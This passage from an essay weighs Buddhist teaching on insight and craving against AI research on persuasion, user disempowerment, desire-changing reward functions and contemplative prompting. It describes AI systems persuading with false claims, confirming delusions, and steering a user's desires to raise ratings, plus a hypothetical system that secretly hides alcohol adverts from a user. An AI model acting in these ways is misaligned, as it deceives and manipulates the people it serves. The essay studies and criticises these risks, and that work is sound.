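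The number of factual claims in a conversation, true or false, predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Across the 13 groups the researchers compared, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in opinion change, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell when a persuader was giving them false information. False claims were as closely associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

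The Buddha persuaded people too, so persuasion alone doesn't conflict with the knowledge claim. But these participants felt they had learned something whether or not it was true. They were relying on something like "the seeming competence of a speaker", one of the ten grounds the Buddha told the Kalamas not to go by. Most of the change in their opinions also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

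There are two reasons not to apply this directly to spiritual advice. The researchers told the AI systems to persuade, which most people who ask a chatbot about craving would not do. Also, few people can check a claim about national policy against their own experience, but anyone can watch what greed does to them. A person who did watch would depend less on the chatbot's account, however many claims it contained.

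Even the feeling of having seen something for oneself can mislead. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, used anagrams to produce that feeling artificially. In an example from Indiana Public Media (2023), participants unscrambled "ithlium" in the sentence "ithlium is the lightest of all metals" and then rated how true the sentence was. According to the abstract in Lewis (2020), *I Knew It*, the 300 participants rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the statements were false.

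A follow-up, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, tested broader beliefs, such as "people's core qualities are fixed". In an experiment with 3,000 people, those who solved an anagram and had an "aha" moment rated such beliefs as truer. In a second, with 1,564 people, this happened only if the statement and the "aha" moment came together.

Solving "ithlium" tells a person which metal the sentence is about, but it isn't evidence that the sentence is true. The feeling of discovery came from solving the puzzle, and participants transferred some of it to the statement. When the Buddha asked the Kalamas whether greed leads to harm, any feeling of discovery was about greed itself. A chatbot could ask questions like that, but it could also give someone a riddle about the self and follow it with a doctrine that the riddle doesn't support. Warren, who reported on the first study for the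 British Psychological Society, suggests that advertisers may already be using riddles this way. The experiments didn't involve chatbots, and they changed people's ratings rather than how they lived.

### Handing over one's judgment

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs that people were giving up too much to an AI system. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They say a conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it leaves them holding false beliefs, making value judgments that aren't really theirs, or acting in ways that don't fit their values.

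They usually couldn't see what people did after a conversation, so they mostly measured the potential for these harms. Another copy of Claude rated each conversation from "none" to "severe". Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, in which the chatbot confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those about software.

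Some users asked the chatbot what to text a partner and sent its words unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others addressed the chatbot as "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The most dependent users asked questions like "should I shower or eat first" and became distressed about running out of messages.

This last group comes closest to what the Buddha warned against when he told the monks to be islands to themselves. He wanted their practice to continue after they lost a teacher, and these users could hardly get through a morning without the chatbot. But the study doesn't show that the chatbot made them dependent. About a quarter of those with moderate or severe dependence had no working support from other people, and some may have turned to the chatbot for that reason.

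Sharma and colleagues don't treat all reliance as harmful. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill, but not necessarily any power to live by their values. The Buddha also let monks rely on teachers for a great deal. But he differs from Sharma and colleagues on values, which they regard as "something that each person must discover for themselves". By their standard, a chatbot that helps a man pursue wealth he truly values hasn't taken control from him. A Buddhist would agree that the man made his own choice, but would add that he is still craving wealth.

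The study has several limitations. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone over time. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but many "moderate" cases could still have been rated "mild" or "severe". The researchers also warn that other chatbots may have different rates.

One finding was that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval was above average even when the chatbot had led people to adopt false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. It was well below average when people had acted against their own values, and many of them said so. A company that trained a chatbot only to win approval could therefore reward it for misleading people.

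### A target that a system can meet by changing desires

An AI system that aimed to reduce suffering could do so by improving people's lives or by changing what they want, so it may not be safer than one that aimed to win approval. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* how a system can change what people want without anyone intending it.

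Programmers often give an AI system a *reward function*, a rule that scores each outcome, and train it to get the highest total score. The scores represent a person's wishes, which programmers usually assume will stay the same. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, the person's state of mind can change, including through the system's actions, and the same event can then receive a different score.

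In one example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first one −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. His scores total zero after two rounds and 100 after three. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them and plans at least three rounds ahead, its best strategy is to convert him. Nobody programmed it to spread conspiracy theories, and Bob ends up pleased with the system.

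The same reasoning applies to suffering, though Carroll and colleagues don't use it as an example. Suppose a woman is unhappy because her daughter no longer speaks to her, and a system's target is to keep her daily ratings of unhappiness low. It could help her write to her daughter, but the letter might go unanswered, and waiting for a reply would hurt. Or it could keep her busy in the evenings and steer every conversation away from her daughter until she no longer cares. The second plan may well produce lower ratings, and she would be telling the truth when she said she felt fine.

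Buddhists would object that she hasn't understood anything. They can't object merely that the system changed what she wanted, because they believe that suffering ends when people stop craving. She has lost one desire because its reminders disappeared, and she may have lost some of her love for her daughter too, which the Buddha did not ask anyone to give up. Nobody could tell this from liberation by looking at the ratings. The ratings could also lead a system to remove feelings that even a liberated person has. The monk with developed faculties in discourse 152, for example, still feels what is disagreeable.

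Programmers could choose a different target. Carroll and colleagues compare eight and find that each one either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be much use. Four of them would have these effects on a man who drinks:

- If the system scores everything by what he wants at the start, it may go on helping him drink after he has decided to stop.
- If it scores everything by what he wants at the end, it can change him in any way that he will approve of afterwards.
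- If it scores everything by one "correct" state of mind, such as a liberated person's, someone has to decide which state that is, and he may not agree.
- If it may act only when every version of him would like the result at least as much as being left alone, it will often do nothing.

The third option may appeal to Buddhists, but it would give the programmers an authority that the Buddha didn't claim over Bhaddiya, who was free to disagree with him about greed. Carroll and colleagues built simple models and used no data from real people, so they show that these failures are possible, not how often they happen. They also assumed that the system has exact information about what people want, which a real system would have to infer.

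*Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025), also known as *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, proposes building four Buddhist ideas into AI systems: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and "boundless care". Boundless care is meant to motivate "the universal reduction of suffering". Laukkonen also led the anagram study.

They tested the ideas by adding instructions based on them to prompts for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They used 100 prompts from AILuminate, a set of harmful requests, and had another language model score the replies for safety. Most of the added instructions improved the scores, and an instruction combining all the principles did particularly well. But the comparison was with prompts that had no added instruction, so a plain reminder to think carefully about safety might have worked too. The experiment also had no human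 participants, so it couldn't measure any effect on people's suffering, only the safety of GPT-4o's replies to harmful requests.

One rule that Laukkonen and colleagues suggest for future systems is "Regard others' suffering as your own misalignment signal". A system that learned to reduce that signal by any available means would have the same incentive as the system that made the woman forget her daughter. The researchers could reply that boundless care includes people's flourishing as well as their suffering, and that emptiness is supposed to stop a system from fixating on any single goal. These safeguards are sensible on paper, but the test with GPT-4o didn't examine whether they would stop a system from changing people's desires.

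### Four systems for a man who drinks

The three claims can help judge particular uses of AI. In an invented example, a man who drinks every evening could use any of four systems, each of which would lead him to drink less.

| What the system does | Who makes the effort? | What does he learn about his craving? | Could he manage without the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how craving works when he asks | he does | what it told him, until he looks for himself | yes |
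| Asks him at six each evening what he is feeling, as he requested | he does, once it reminds him | what he sees when he looks | perhaps, with practice |
| Secretly hides adverts for alcohol and invitations to the pub | the system | nothing | probably not, and he doesn't know he is using it |
| Controls a brain stimulator that weakens the craving | the system | nothing | no, but he knows that |

The first system gives directions, as Moggallāna did for travellers to Rājagaha. It describes how a pleasant feeling turns into wanting and suggests that he watch this happen, which he still has to do himself. Like any chatbot's explanation of Buddhism, the description might be wrong, but he can check it the next time he wants a drink. The main danger is that he finds it so convincing that he doesn't check.

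The second system takes over a little of the work, because remembering to look is part of the practice. The Pali word for mindfulness, *sati*, also means memory. But a monk who wakes a sleepy meditator with a stick does something similar, and the man using the system chose the reminder himself. The wording of the question matters more than the reminder. If the system asks "Can you feel the tightness in your chest?", he may find tightness whether or not it was there, whereas "What are you feeling?" leaves him to find out. He could test his reliance on the system by switching it off for a month and seeing whether he still stops at six o'clock to look.

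The third system does the most damage to the man's knowledge, although it doesn't touch his brain. He is like the sailor on a ship without alcohol, except that the sailor knows he is at sea, while the man thinks his friends have stopped inviting him out. He may conclude that he has overcome his craving, which he would have no reason to believe if he knew about the filter. The system also fails the test that separates teaching from manipulation in the Buddha's conversation with Bhaddiya, because it works only if he doesn't look into it.

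If he had asked for the filter, most of these objections would disappear. The Buddha told new monks to guard their senses and find a secluded place to meditate, and a man who blocks adverts for alcohol is doing something similar. His craving would remain, but he would have some quiet in which to examine it.

The fourth system is the most drastic, and nobody has yet shown that such a device works. Suppose this one does, and he agreed to it knowing its effect. Then he is better off than with the filter in one respect, because no one has deceived him. But he has done nothing about his craving except agree to the treatment, and he has learned nothing about it. If the system's only target is a low reading for craving, it could also suppress his other desires, including any wish to understand why he drinks.

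If the same stimulator instead steadied his attention for ten minutes and then switched off, and he spent the next half hour observing his desire, he would again do most of the work himself.
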